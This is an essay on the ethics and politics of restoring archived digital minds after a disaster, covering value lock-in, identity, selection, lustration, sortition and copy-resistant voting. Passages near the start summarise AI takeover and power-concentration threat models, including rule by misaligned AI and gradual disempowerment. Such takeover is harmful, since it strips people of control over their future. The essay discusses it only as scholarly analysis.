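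MacAskill had made the wider case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. He argued that AI systems or uploaded people could preserve the values of whoever was in power, and that with no competing value systems left, the ruling ideology might last as long as civilisation. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is now relatively easy to shape, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

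Hanson mainly doubted that a single power could take over. He argued that immortality doesn't lead to dominance, giving the example of bacteria, which compete all the time and which biologists until recently thought immortal. He thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios came close to explaining how a takeover could happen. In that scenario, one AI system very quickly becomes vastly more capable than all of humanity, which Hanson considered unlikely.

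*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem. The estimate is a personal judgement with wide ranges. Routes led by the head of an AI company alone account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government would notice the company's growing power and could stop it. After a global catastrophe, the company that owned the surviving vault might have no government to stop it.

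Values could also become permanent in a world of rival powers. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, each power could fix its own values behind secure borders. Shulman suggested that governments made up of different lineages could also enforce treaties with joint inspection teams. Any member could raise the alarm, all messages would be short and public, and the inspectors would return to their saved states afterwards, so that none could take military secrets home. Such agreements, repeated on a larger scale, could join many rivals into one power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says that a constitution for a global government could last for an extremely long time once no outside state competed with it.

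Where competition continued, it might replace the restorer's values without preserving anyone else's. Karnofsky expected competition to favour the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital minds, perhaps until they did little except gather resources.

Hanson and MacAskill also disagree about how to prevent lock-in. MacAskill wants institutions that protect a variety of values and give humanity time to reflect, though he accepts the paradox that these institutions would themselves have to be locked in to some degree. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could impose its own values. A restored city would face a smaller version of this problem, because a guardian with enough authority to keep the archive open might also have enough to close it.

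Good intentions are a poor reason to make values permanent. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether than lock in even open-minded values. One reason, given in an interview he recorded with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, is that people who lock in their best guesses may also lock in mistakes they can't yet see.

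### Do the restored people hold the power?

All this matters less if the residents' values no longer decide what the city does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI systems replace workers, officials and artists, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence. In their account, competition is enough to cause this without any AI system plotting to take over, because organisations that keep people in important roles lose to those that replace them.

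A city rebuilding after a disaster might have hardware for only a tenth of its old population, so it would be under particular pressure to use AI systems wherever they needed less computing power than a restored person. The residents might argue for years about whom to wake next, while those systems ran the power supply, set prices and decided which requests for hardware to grant.

*AGI and Lock-in* implies that if AI systems become powerful before anyone can align them, the most likely alternative to lock-in by humans is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. Finnveden and his co-authors also expect AGI before brain emulation, so who holds power may already be settled by the time anyone can restore a human mind.

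AI systems that obey people could also preserve old values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) mathematically model populations whose norms change while people use AI frequently. They warn of value lock-in when the AI's alignment does not adapt to those changes. In a restored city, an AI system from before the catastrophe might keep applying the norms of its last update as the residents' views changed.

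The objection therefore changes which of the restorer's choices matters most. If restored people run the city, an auditor should look at who they are and how many copies of each are running. If AI systems run it, the auditor should look at which versions the restorer started, whose instructions they follow and who can change those instructions. In that case, a restorer could revive all 1,000 archived minds once each and still leave them very little to decide.

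## Is it ever right to choose minds by their values?

Residents who wake in a city run by AI systems may have little to decide, but those still in the archive have a more basic complaint, because they are missing their lives.

### Killing, failing to rescue or delay

The earthquake stopped the residents' minds, so a restorer who leaves a resident in storage has not killed her in the ordinary sense. Never waking her when the city has spare hardware resembles refusing to throw a rope to a drowning stranger. If the restorer wakes her in the eighth year, leaving her in storage was a delay. Deleting her only snapshot would come closest to killing her, because it would destroy what survived the earthquake.

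Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, make a similar distinction for future AI systems that the law might recognise as persons. They argue that switching off such a system while saving its state would restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's, but would leave its existence intact. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep without ageing, and say the system loses no future opportunities. But a person suspended while the city carries on does lose opportunities, and may wake to find that her younger brother is now much older than she is.

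Delay can also turn into refusal, because a committee can postpone a restoration every year without admitting that it never intends to allow it. This is one reason Alexander and Simon want suspensions to have time limits and regular reviews.

It is unclear whether a stored resident is dead while waiting to be restored. The philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes discuss the same puzzle about people preserved at very low temperatures in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024). If death is irreversible by definition, whether such a person is dead today depends on what technology can do centuries from now. In the digital city it would depend on the committee's next vote, which is even stranger. One way to avoid this is to accept that a dead person can come back to life. Whether or not a stored resident counts as dead, a restorer who can revive them has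 much the same reason to do so.

Waking someone can be bad for them. *Cryonics for all?* argues from beneficence that governments might promote cryonic preservation, and says the most serious objection is the risk that whoever revives the preserved people will make them suffer. A resident might reasonably prefer to stay in storage than to be woken as cheap labour in a city her enemies control. But the restorer would be a poor judge of what she would prefer, and could find out by checking her earlier instructions or by waking her and asking.

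### Is the restored person the same person?

All this assumes that the woman who wakes is the woman who was stored. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), the philosopher Derek Parfit contrasts two views. Reductionists think that being the same person over time just consists in other facts, such as links of memory and character, while their opponents think identity is a further fact. Parfit was a reductionist, and thought that psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, is what matters in survival. A snapshot preserves these, so on his view restoration gives the resident what matters.

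In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively agree that emulation can be a form of survival and compare it to waking from a coma. Other philosophers think that a person is a living animal, or that survival needs an unbroken physical process. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) sets out a theory that ties experience to a system's own causal history. If the theory is right, restoring a saved state may end one history and start a successor who merely remembers it, with no general guarantee that the original's experience continues.

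Philosophers are divided on whether a person survives being destroyed and copied. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third of the philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. When the PhilPapers survey repeated the question in 2020, about 40 percent answered that the traveller dies and 35 percent that the traveller survives. The 2020 survey also asked for the first time about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and 54 percent answered that the person dies and 27 percent that the person survives. The residents of the digital city were already software when the earthquake struck, so their case is closer to the traveller's than to the brain replacement.

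If a resident survives by being restored, leaving her in storage withholds her own life from her. If she doesn't, she died in the earthquake, and the restorer is deciding whether to create a new person with her memories. That new person doesn't exist yet and can't complain about not being created. The dead resident might still have a claim, as people do when they leave a will, and Bostrom and Shulman think one can plausibly say that accurate replicas benefit the dead. But her claim would be much weaker than a claim to rescue.

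The committee has to act before anyone can settle whether a person survives by being restored from a backup. A restorer who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they do, and who leaves 900,000 residents in storage permanently, should expect a loss as bad as failing to rescue 360,000 people. Later science may not settle the question either, though Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that the discovery of DNA gave people a new fact to care about when they asked who a child's father was.

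Whether a restorer believes that waking a backup rescues the original person or creates a stranger, the same view has to apply to everyone. The city's residents paid for backups because they expected to survive. A committee that counts waking its allies as rescue and waking its opponents as creating strangers has picked its view in each case for political reasons.

### The case for selecting

Because hardware is scarce, the committee must restore people in some order, and a lottery is not obviously the fairest way to choose it. Suppose the city could add 100,000 places a year after a random first wave, but 200,000 after a first wave of engineers. With engineers first, the last resident would wait about four and a half years instead of nine. Someone passed over for an engineer could accept that reasoning, because she would leave storage sooner. Hospitals use a similar argument when they vaccinate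 nurses first in an epidemic.

This justifies choosing people for their skills, even though their values come with the skills. Choosing people for their values needs a separate argument, and the best one is safety. If a faction caused the catastrophe deliberately, waking its members before the city could defend itself would be reckless. The law already allows governments to confine people who have done nothing wrong, such as carriers of a dangerous infection. Alexander and Simon point out that courts ask for the least restrictive measure that will work and expect evidence about the particular person. They would also let an agent speak for a suspended mind at its hearing.

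Under those conditions, a shared opinion is not proof of danger. Suppose 400 of the 400,000 residents who put security first had helped cause the disaster. Excluding everyone with that priority would keep 999 innocent people in storage for each guilty one. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a company that destroys emulations because they might become dangerous. They compare this to assassinating innocent scientists whose abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused.

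Even the guilty are a hard case if their backups predate the crime. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, an AI person who commits a crime in July, dies, and is restored from a backup made in March. She could argue that if the March backup had been started immediately in a second body, nobody would blame that copy for what the original did in July. The actual case differs only in that the backup started later. If she is right, punishment cannot justify leaving a saboteur's earlier self in storage. The restorer could still refuse to restore him for fear that he would do the same again, but that relies on a prediction about someone who had not yet decided to do it.

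Bostrom and Shulman offer a broader reason to select, which is to keep open the possibility of an arrangement that nearly everyone could accept. They propose that we prefer to create minds whose combined preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, or of other minds that will come to exist. This matters more for minds with greater power. Shulman had earlier hoped that "careful selection, testing, and cultivation" would give the first emulations benevolent characters, since their copies might one day dominate the world.

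Both proposals are sensible for new minds but poorly suited to an archive. When a company rejects a design for an AI system, nobody loses a life they were already living. A volunteer whom Shulman's selectors turned down could normally carry on as a biological human. But a stored resident may have a half-finished book, a debt to a neighbour and a son who is already awake, and she can't get back to any of this unless someone restores her.

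Bostrom and Shulman's proposal might even count against a partisan restorer. If stored residents count as part of the existing population, only the extra copies are new minds. In the archive with 400 supporters and 600 opponents of a policy, running three copies of each supporter would create hundreds of new minds whose preferences conflict with those of the stored majority. The proposal supports excluding the opponents only if they no longer count as part of the existing population, which is the point in dispute.

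### The case against

Choosing which minds to restore by their values punishes people for their opinions, or at least treats them as a punishment would. A court that jailed someone for ranking security above freedom would violate freedom of thought. Leaving a mind in storage indefinitely takes away more than prison does, since prisoners can write letters, appeal and see their families.

Selection also denies political equality. Bradley and Saad argue that rational agents have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that govern them, and that disenfranchising an emulation therefore wrongs it. A resident in storage cannot vote on the rules she will wake up to, or on whether she will wake at all, so her opponents win because she is absent rather than because they out-argued her.

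Whoever chooses which minds to restore also has a conflict of interest. Most people think their own values are the reasonable ones, so even an honest committee asked to exclude "dangerous" outlooks will probably start with those it already dislikes. The committee also benefits from its choices, because the minds it restores are more likely to approve of it. Such conflicts are why due process requires impartial decision-makers.

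Choosing minds by their values also harms the people who are restored. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms those who reject it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from having to answer it. Suppose a restorer is 90 percent sure that some policy is right and revives only its supporters. By that estimate, there is a 10 percent chance that the people left in storage were right, and nobody who was revived will make their case.

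One argument for choosing minds by their values is that some people's values would lead them to suppress disagreement, such as a resident who would delete her opponents' backups if she won an election. But a city can guard against her without keeping her in storage. It could bar her from posts in the archive and the police, much as several European countries barred people who had served fallen dictatorships from certain public jobs.

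### What happened when states barred people from office

After 1945 the Allies tried to remove Nazis from German public life. In the American zone, under a law of March 1946, local tribunals sorted suspects into five groups, from major offenders to the exonerated. They could send people to labour camps, confiscate their property, ban them from public jobs or fine them. The tribunals handled roughly 950,000 people's cases and classed fewer than 2,000 as major offenders and about half as "followers", who usually paid a fine. Separate courts tried people for particular crimes and sentenced some to death, but nobody proposed removing everyone who had supported Hitler.

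The purge did not change many minds quickly. In American surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent of Germans in the US occupation zone called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out. By August 1947, 55 percent did. The dismissals did not last either. A 1951 law let most dismissed civil servants return. Of the 170 lawyers in senior posts at the West German justice ministry between 1949 and 1973, 90 had been members of the Nazi party.

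West Germany nevertheless became a stable democracy, with millions of former Nazis among its voters. Prosperity, new institutions, foreign troops and a younger generation probably all contributed, so nobody can say how much denazification helped. The case shows that a society can recover from a murderous ideology without excluding everyone who believed in it. A restored city might have more trouble recovering, since it might have no outside power to protect its new constitution.

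After 1989 several post-communist countries adopted lustration, the checking of officials for links to the old regime. A Czechoslovak law of 1991 barred former secret policemen, their informers and senior party officials from many public posts. It was meant to last five years, but the Czech parliament extended it and later removed the time limit. In 1992 the constitutional court struck out a category of people whom the secret police had listed only as possible collaborators. The law did not cover elected office, and communists sat in the Czech parliament until 2021. Poland chose a milder method in 1997. Officials had to declare whether they had worked for the secret services, and lost their posts only if they lied about it.

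The political scientist Roman David compared methods of dealing with compromised officials in surveys and experiments in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. The results suggest that dismissing these officials can raise trust in government but may make reconciliation harder, while giving them a second chance can do the reverse. The studies measured what citizens think of officials, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's deeper values changed.

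Under both policies, officials judged people mostly by what they had done or which posts they had held, and made many mistakes. Someone wrongly barred from the civil service could find another job and campaign against the law, but a person wrongly left in storage cannot object. Waking her and barring her from sensitive posts would achieve much of the same safety and do far less harm if the committee is wrong.

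### The young man or the old one?

A restorer can also select values by choosing between snapshots of one person. Parfit described a case that illustrates the problem, which Beck (1989) quotes in full in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his socialism will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and wants her to regard any older man without them as someone else. When he asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she refuses.

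Parfit thought the wife was right to consider herself bound to the young man, who no longer exists to release her. Beck objects that Parfit also thinks nobody can bind someone else by a promise. If the older man really is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. The change is also never complete, because the older man still has many of the younger one's memories and projects, and she made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him.

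Suppose the archive holds Parfit's Russian at 25 and at 45, and the restorer, who is a socialist, wakes only the younger man. The restorer might claim to be honouring the young man's ideals. But the young man asked only that the peasants get the land, not that anyone replace his older self. In Parfit's story, the older man is still there to argue with his wife. Beck's objection is stronger here because whether the older man lives at all would depend on the young man's ideals.

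The man in the later snapshot remembers being young, but the man in the earlier one knows nothing of the next twenty years. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) defines continuity by what a mind now remembers as its own past and uses in its decisions. By that definition, the older man continues the younger one but not the reverse, so waking the older man preserves something of both.

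Restoring a mind from an older snapshot erases more of it. Schwitzgebel compares backups made five months ago, ten years ago and at the age of five. Losing five months resembles amnesia, while returning as a small child is much closer to death. If Shriya had promised in July to give some lectures, perhaps her five-month-old backup should give them, but a backup from five years earlier might not have to.

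The latest snapshot can still be the wrong one to wake if the person's last change was not really his own, for example because a government brainwashed him. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states observe the effects of a mental modification and then approve or veto it. Yoshizawa and Kanai similarly propose having the earlier and later states judge the same outcomes. A restorer could wake both versions of the Russian and ask them, but there would then be two people with an interest in staying awake.

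A written instruction could help but wouldn't settle every case. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier wishes of someone with dementia should govern their care, even if the person now seems content. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient's present interests matter more. Dworkin's argument relies on the patient having lost the ability to make such judgements. The middle-aged Russian can still make them and has only stopped being a socialist, so his younger self has a much weaker claim to overrule him.

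### Consent and the interests of each copy

A resident who agreed to a backup did not necessarily agree to be restored as fifty people. The committee could start one copy of the chip designer, explain the emergency and ask whether she agrees to be copied. If she does, each new copy will remember agreeing, so at first the consent is as much theirs as hers. After a year of separate life, one of them may want to stop designing chips, and the others cannot make that decision for her.

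Consent is also a weak safeguard if the restorer chooses whom to ask. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person might agree to be copied so many times that the copies form an enormous exploited underclass. A committee that searched a million snapshots for someone willing to work without rest would probably find one, but her agreement would be weak evidence that the work was fair, because the committee had selected her for her willingness.

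Stopping copies raises harder questions than starting them. Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that if welfare depends on goals and commitments, identical copies share the same interests, so deleting one a moment after copying may harm nobody. The potential harm grows as the copies diverge. If welfare depends on experience, each copy may count separately from the start. Bradley and Saad add that a benefit to one emulation cannot make up for a wrong to another. By that reasoning, the committee could not excuse deleting forty-nine designers after the emergency by giving the fiftieth a comfortable retirement.

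### Many copies of a few, or one copy of many?

The first year's 100,000 places could hold one copy each of 100,000 residents, or 100 copies each of 1,000 residents. The main theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them, rank these options differently.

On the total view, the better plan is the one that produces more welfare, summed over every life. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right and every life is equally good, the two plans are equally good on the total view. Copying the 1,000 residents would be better if they were even slightly happier than average, or if their copies were slightly cheaper to run.

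Kent finds this hard to accept. In one of his thought experiments, a computer can run Alice's life many times or run the lives of many different people once each. All the lives are equally good and cut off from the world. The intuition he calls "replication inferiority" is that repeating Alice's life is worth less than adding new people. A more extreme intuition, "replication futility", is that the repeats add nothing. On that view, running the lives of 1,000 people a hundred times each is worth only as much as running them once, a hundredth of the value of running 100,000 different lives. Kent also thinks it unjust to give Alice many lives and everyone else none.

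Kent's argument extends to near-copies, since a slight glitch in one copy would not make it much more valuable. But the digital city's copies would live in different homes and meet different people. Any reduction in value due to repetition should shrink as they diverge, and after thirty years it might be small.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If restoration is survival, the copying plan is worse for the 99,000 additional residents who stay in storage. It does little for the 1,000, since Parfit thought dividing into two people was about as good as ordinary survival, even though dividing doubles the years to be lived. On these views, waking more residents would then clearly be better. If restoration isn't survival, everyone who wakes is a new person under either plan, so person-affecting views would give little reason to prefer one plan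 to the other, apart from the effects on any survivors.

Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon tests a principle by comparing the complaints that individuals could make against it. A resident who stays in storage so that someone else can have a hundredth copy has a serious complaint, while someone who gets only one copy has hardly any. Before the earthquake, a resident who didn't know whom the committee would favour would have had a 10 percent chance of waking in the first year if each person chosen got one copy, and a 0.1 percent chance if each got a hundred. But she could not reasonably object to fifty chip designers if they would build the hardware that gets her out of storage years earlier.

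Another kind of contract theory weights people by their bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that this comes close to "might makes right". Stored minds would do worst under such a theory because they have nothing to offer and cannot threaten anyone.

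## Which rules would limit the restorer's influence?

Stored minds have nothing to bargain with, so they depend on rules the city adopts before a catastrophe and on people willing to enforce those rules afterwards, as international officials did for many of Bosnia's refugees.

The archive of 1,000 minds is a convenient test case for such rules. It held 400 supporters of a policy and 600 opponents. The restorer revived 320 supporters and 180 opponents, ran three copies of each revived supporter, and used older snapshots for 60 of these opponents. Together, these choices raised support from 40 to 89 percent.

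| Rule | Share of votes for the policy |
|---|---|
| No rule | 89% |
| Latest snapshots only | 84% |
| One vote per restored lineage | 76% |
| One vote per restored lineage, latest snapshots only | 64% |
| The same, plus a vote in trust for each stored mind | 40% |
| Lottery for 500 places, one copy each, latest snapshots | 40% on average |
| Everyone restored, one copy each, latest snapshots | 40% |

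Giving each lineage one vote cancels the effect of copies, but support is still 76 percent because the 320 revived supporters and the 60 minds from older snapshots cast 380 of the 500 votes. Using the latest snapshots as well lowers support to 64 percent. The rest of the shift comes from the choice of whom to revive.

Restoring everyone once removes the whole shift, but it could take a decade, so the other rules matter mostly until that is finished. The rule also needs exceptions for people who refuse to be restored. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital people might have a right to leave some conditions permanently, which would prohibit anyone from reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. Refusals could shift opinion slightly. If 10 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents had left instructions not to wake them, support would be 43 percent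 instead of 40.

A few people may also be too dangerous to wake before the city has a working police force. An exception for them would have little political effect, since leaving five dangerous supporters in storage would lower support by only 0.3 points. Extending the exception to everyone who shares their outlook, however, could decide elections.

### Drawing minds by lot

If the hardware can run only 500 minds, the restorer can choose them by lottery. On average, 40 percent of those chosen would support the policy, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a majority for it is practically impossible. The standard error would be 2.2 points with a very large archive, but it is smaller here because the lottery selects half of all the minds.

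A first batch of 50 is riskier, because about one draw in twenty gives supporters at least 26 places, a majority that lets them control who wakes next. The restorer can remove this risk through stratified selection, dividing the archive into groups and drawing from each in proportion to its size, here 20 of the 400 supporters and 30 of the 600 opponents. Every mind still has a 5 percent chance of a place.

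Philosophers disagree about what makes a lottery fair. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* follows John Broome's view that fairness depends on people's chances before the draw. By that standard, a simple lottery is fair even if 26 supporters win. Others judge fairness only by the result. Stratified selection does well by both standards because it gives everyone an equal chance and produces a representative batch.

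Organisers of citizens' assemblies have worked on a similar problem for years. An assembly is a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public question and recommend what to do. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisers invite thousands of people at random, but only some volunteer, and graduates volunteer more often than others. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer program draws a panel that meets them. To fill the quotas, the program has to give people from groups with few volunteers a better chance of being selected than other volunteers.

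An older program met the quotas but gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In one pool of 1,727 people for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4 percent, but the least favoured had at most 0.03 percent. Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow. In that pool, it raised the minimum to 2.6 percent. Across ten real assemblies, Leximin's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of what an equal lottery would have given.

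A complete archive makes the task easier, because nobody in storage can decline an invitation. But if the archive is biased, the restorer must again choose between giving everyone in it an equal chance and using quotas to guarantee a batch that matches the old city. Suppose, as before, that only 320 supporters and 180 opponents could afford backups. A batch of 50 that matches the old city still needs 20 supporters and 30 opponents, so each stored supporter has about a 6 percent chance of a place and each stored opponent has about a 17 percent chance.

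In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) argue that Leximin has a weakness: it draws from only a few possible panels, so some volunteers' chances are closely tied together. Their method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In effect, it draws people at random and starts again until a panel meets the quotas, although the actual program is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. If the quotas cover groups that do not overlap, the method is the same as stratified selection.

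Lotteries are easy to rig when nobody can watch them. A restorer could secretly repeat the simple draw for 50 places until their supporters had a majority, which would take about 20 attempts on average. A public draw would prevent this, and de Azevedo and Gölz show how to run their method as a physical lottery.

The main drawback of a lottery is a slower recovery, since most of those drawn will not know how to repair a power line. The committee could reserve some places for skilled workers, set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. In the digital city, 55 percent of people in the repair trades put security first, compared with 40 percent of all residents. If the committee reserves 10,000 of the first 100,000 places for those trades and fills the rest by lot from all residents, about 41.5 percent of the first electorate will put security first.

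### Who chooses the categories?

Stratifying by opinion works only if the restorer knows what the stored minds think. Otherwise, the restorer could stratify by something related to opinion, such as home district. Suppose half of the 1,000 minds come from a district where 70 percent support the policy, and half from one where 10 percent do. Drawing 25 minds from each district lowers the chance of a majority for the policy from about 5 percent to 2 percent. Most districts differ much less, so stratifying by them would help less.

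Quotas for single characteristics can also miss combinations. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with enough women and enough young people but too few young women. Similarly, a batch could have the right numbers of supporters and engineers, but every engineer could be a supporter, leaving one side running the power plants.

The obvious remedy is a quota for every combination of characteristics, but *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that the number of quotas can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of minds in the example. Someone therefore has to decide which characteristics matter, and that person gains some of the influence the lottery was meant to remove.

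Leaving a group without a quota mostly exposes it to chance. To measure how much, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels still met that category's quotas. Their method met them more often than programs like Leximin, which in a fair number of cases never could. A quota larger than the group's real share does more harm, because it shifts every draw in the same direction. A restorer who reserved half the places for "essential workers" could shift opinion considerably while following the published procedure exactly.

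People can also misreport their characteristics. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes Leximin as vulnerable to this because it raises low chances of selection without regard to how high other chances become. A volunteer can therefore gain a lot by pretending to belong to a rare group. Stored minds can't lie about themselves after the catastrophe, but residents who knew the rules could have falsely registered under a rare trade years earlier, and whoever keeps the files could alter them.

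The restorer could get better information by waking a copy of each mind and questioning it, but this is intrusive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that it would be deeply disrespectful to examine a prospective fellow citizen's psychology in detail before granting them equal standing. Choosing people by district or trade is less accurate but avoids such interviews.

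### Equal votes and unlimited copies

Copies would be a problem even in a perfectly representative city, because anyone with spare hardware could add voters before an election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate their creation. Shulman and Bostrom add that humans would do the same if they could duplicate themselves, because otherwise whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" would win.

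A voting method in which extra copies gave no advantage would avoid this choice. Computer scientists have looked for one because one person can vote in an online election under several email addresses. They call a method false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using more than one identity.

Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that such methods can respond very little to voters' preferences. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the best one for two options, which adopts an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin. A voter who prefers A can't gain from extra votes under this method. If nobody else votes for B, one vote for A is enough to win. If others vote only for B, one vote for A forces the coin toss and further votes change nothing. If both options already have votes, the coin decides regardless. So even if 100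 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. With three or more options, the best method picks two at random and applies the same rule to them.

The reasoning for two options is short. Write P(a,b) for the chance that A wins when a people vote for A and b people vote for B. Once A has at least one vote, another vote for A must not raise P, or somebody could gain from a second identity. It must not lower P either, or some supporters of A would do better to stay at home. P is therefore the same for every a of 1 or more, and by the same argument for every b of 1 or more. So:

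P(400,600) = P(1,1) = 1/2

P(1,1) has to be one half because the method treats both options alike. In the archive of 1,000 minds, this method would completely remove both the restorer's influence and the residents', since any disagreement leads to a coin toss.

Conitzer allowed for cheats who cast several different ballots, but a newly started copy would probably just repeat the original's ballot. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider only repeated ballots and still find that no voting rule without randomness can stop people from gaining by repetition, never leave them worse off for voting, and treat all options alike.

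A city can still use voting methods that deliberately favour one option. For example, it could delete a snapshot only if every voter agrees. Nobody would then gain by making extra copies of people who want the deletion, because the copies couldn't outvote a single objector. However, one resident could block a deletion for ever, which may be acceptable for an archive but would paralyse ordinary government.

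Charging for extra votes can also help. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each extra vote costs an amount c, where getting one's way is worth 1. If both options have votes, their method gives the leading option this chance of winning, up to a maximum of 1:

chance = 1/2 + c × lead in votes

An extra vote then raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, the cost of adding a vote, so it is never worth more than it costs. At a cost of 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of four makes victory certain. When the electorate is large, the method almost always picks the option most people prefer.

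This works much less well when voters share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best method that resists groups of voters who do so. If extra votes cost 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, that method picks the less popular option at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates. Copies of one mind would be well suited to forming such a group. Copying might also cost nothing overall, since a working copy could earn more than its hardware costs, and a restorer would be using the city's hardware anyway.

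### Keeping a record of lineages

Majority voting therefore needs a reliable way to tell which voters are copies of one another. Conitzer and Yokoo review several checks for human voters, and most would fail in the digital city. One is a memory test that people can pass once but not twice, because the first attempt confuses them on the second. It has not worked reliably even with humans, and a copy started before the first attempt would not be confused. Another is to look for false accounts by their lack of links to real people, but a copy would remember the original's friends, and some of them might vouch for it.

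AI systems are also difficult to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that people can transmit, clone or fork an AI system that has no fixed hardware, and that one machine can run several models. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that AI systems with the standing of persons could split into any number of duplicates and merge again. Partly for this reason, they reject giving such systems human rights on the same terms as humans.

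The city would need a register of which snapshot each running mind started from, and when. Officials would have to make each entry when the mind starts, because copies soon differ and comparing their files later might not show who descends from whom. The restorer should not control the register. If everyone in the archive is awake and each lineage has one vote, the policy loses by 400 votes to 600, but a restorer who could register 201 copies of supporters as separate people would win by 601 to 600.

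A register of lineages does not stop anyone from building new minds. A company could make thousands of slightly different AI systems with the same politics, and each would start a new lineage. The city would also have to regulate the creation of minds, or give votes only to lineages that were in the archive on a reference date, which would exclude newcomers.

### When should a copy get its own vote?

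A rule of one vote per lineage is easy to defend when somebody has just made a copy, but harder to defend thirty years later. By then one of the chip designer's copies might be a farmer and another a judge, and they might disagree about almost everything. Each would have its own interest in political participation, of the kind that Bradley and Saad defend.

In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion about democracy among emulations, one commenter suggests giving copies the vote after a moderate waiting period. The commenter compares them to children, who can learn their parents' values but can't vote for 18 years. The same commenter thinks a required amount of difference from the original would be too easy to fake. Others reply that people could design copies that never diverge. A waiting period would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging afterwards.

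The waiting period would have to run on calendar time, since a fast emulation could live through 18 years in weeks. Even a long period only postpones the effect of copying. If the restorer made 640 extra copies of supporters, everyone else eventually woke, and all the copies then got votes, support would be 63 percent.

Another commenter proposes dividing the original's vote among the copies so the total never grows. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule. In the archive example, support would stay at 40 percent however many copies the restorer made, provided everyone had been restored and the copies kept the original's opinion. But each of a hundred copies would have only a hundredth of a vote. Each copy would also gain influence whenever another stopped running, which is a bad incentive in a city where minds can be deleted.

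Dividing one vote among a person's copies seems fair when that person chooses to make them. It is harder to justify when a committee starts fifty copies of a chip designer in an emergency and each gets a fiftieth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies from illegal mass replication, partly to discourage it. The designer's copies broke no law, so the city might eventually owe them full votes.

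The city could combine these ideas by giving each lineage the same number of permits for voting copies once everyone is back. If every lineage used one permit, the archive's 400 supporters and 600 opponents would become 800 and 1,200, leaving support at 40 percent. The city would have to ban the sale of permits, or rich lineages could buy extra votes. Copies without a permit, however, might live for decades without a separate vote.

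### Votes for minds still in storage

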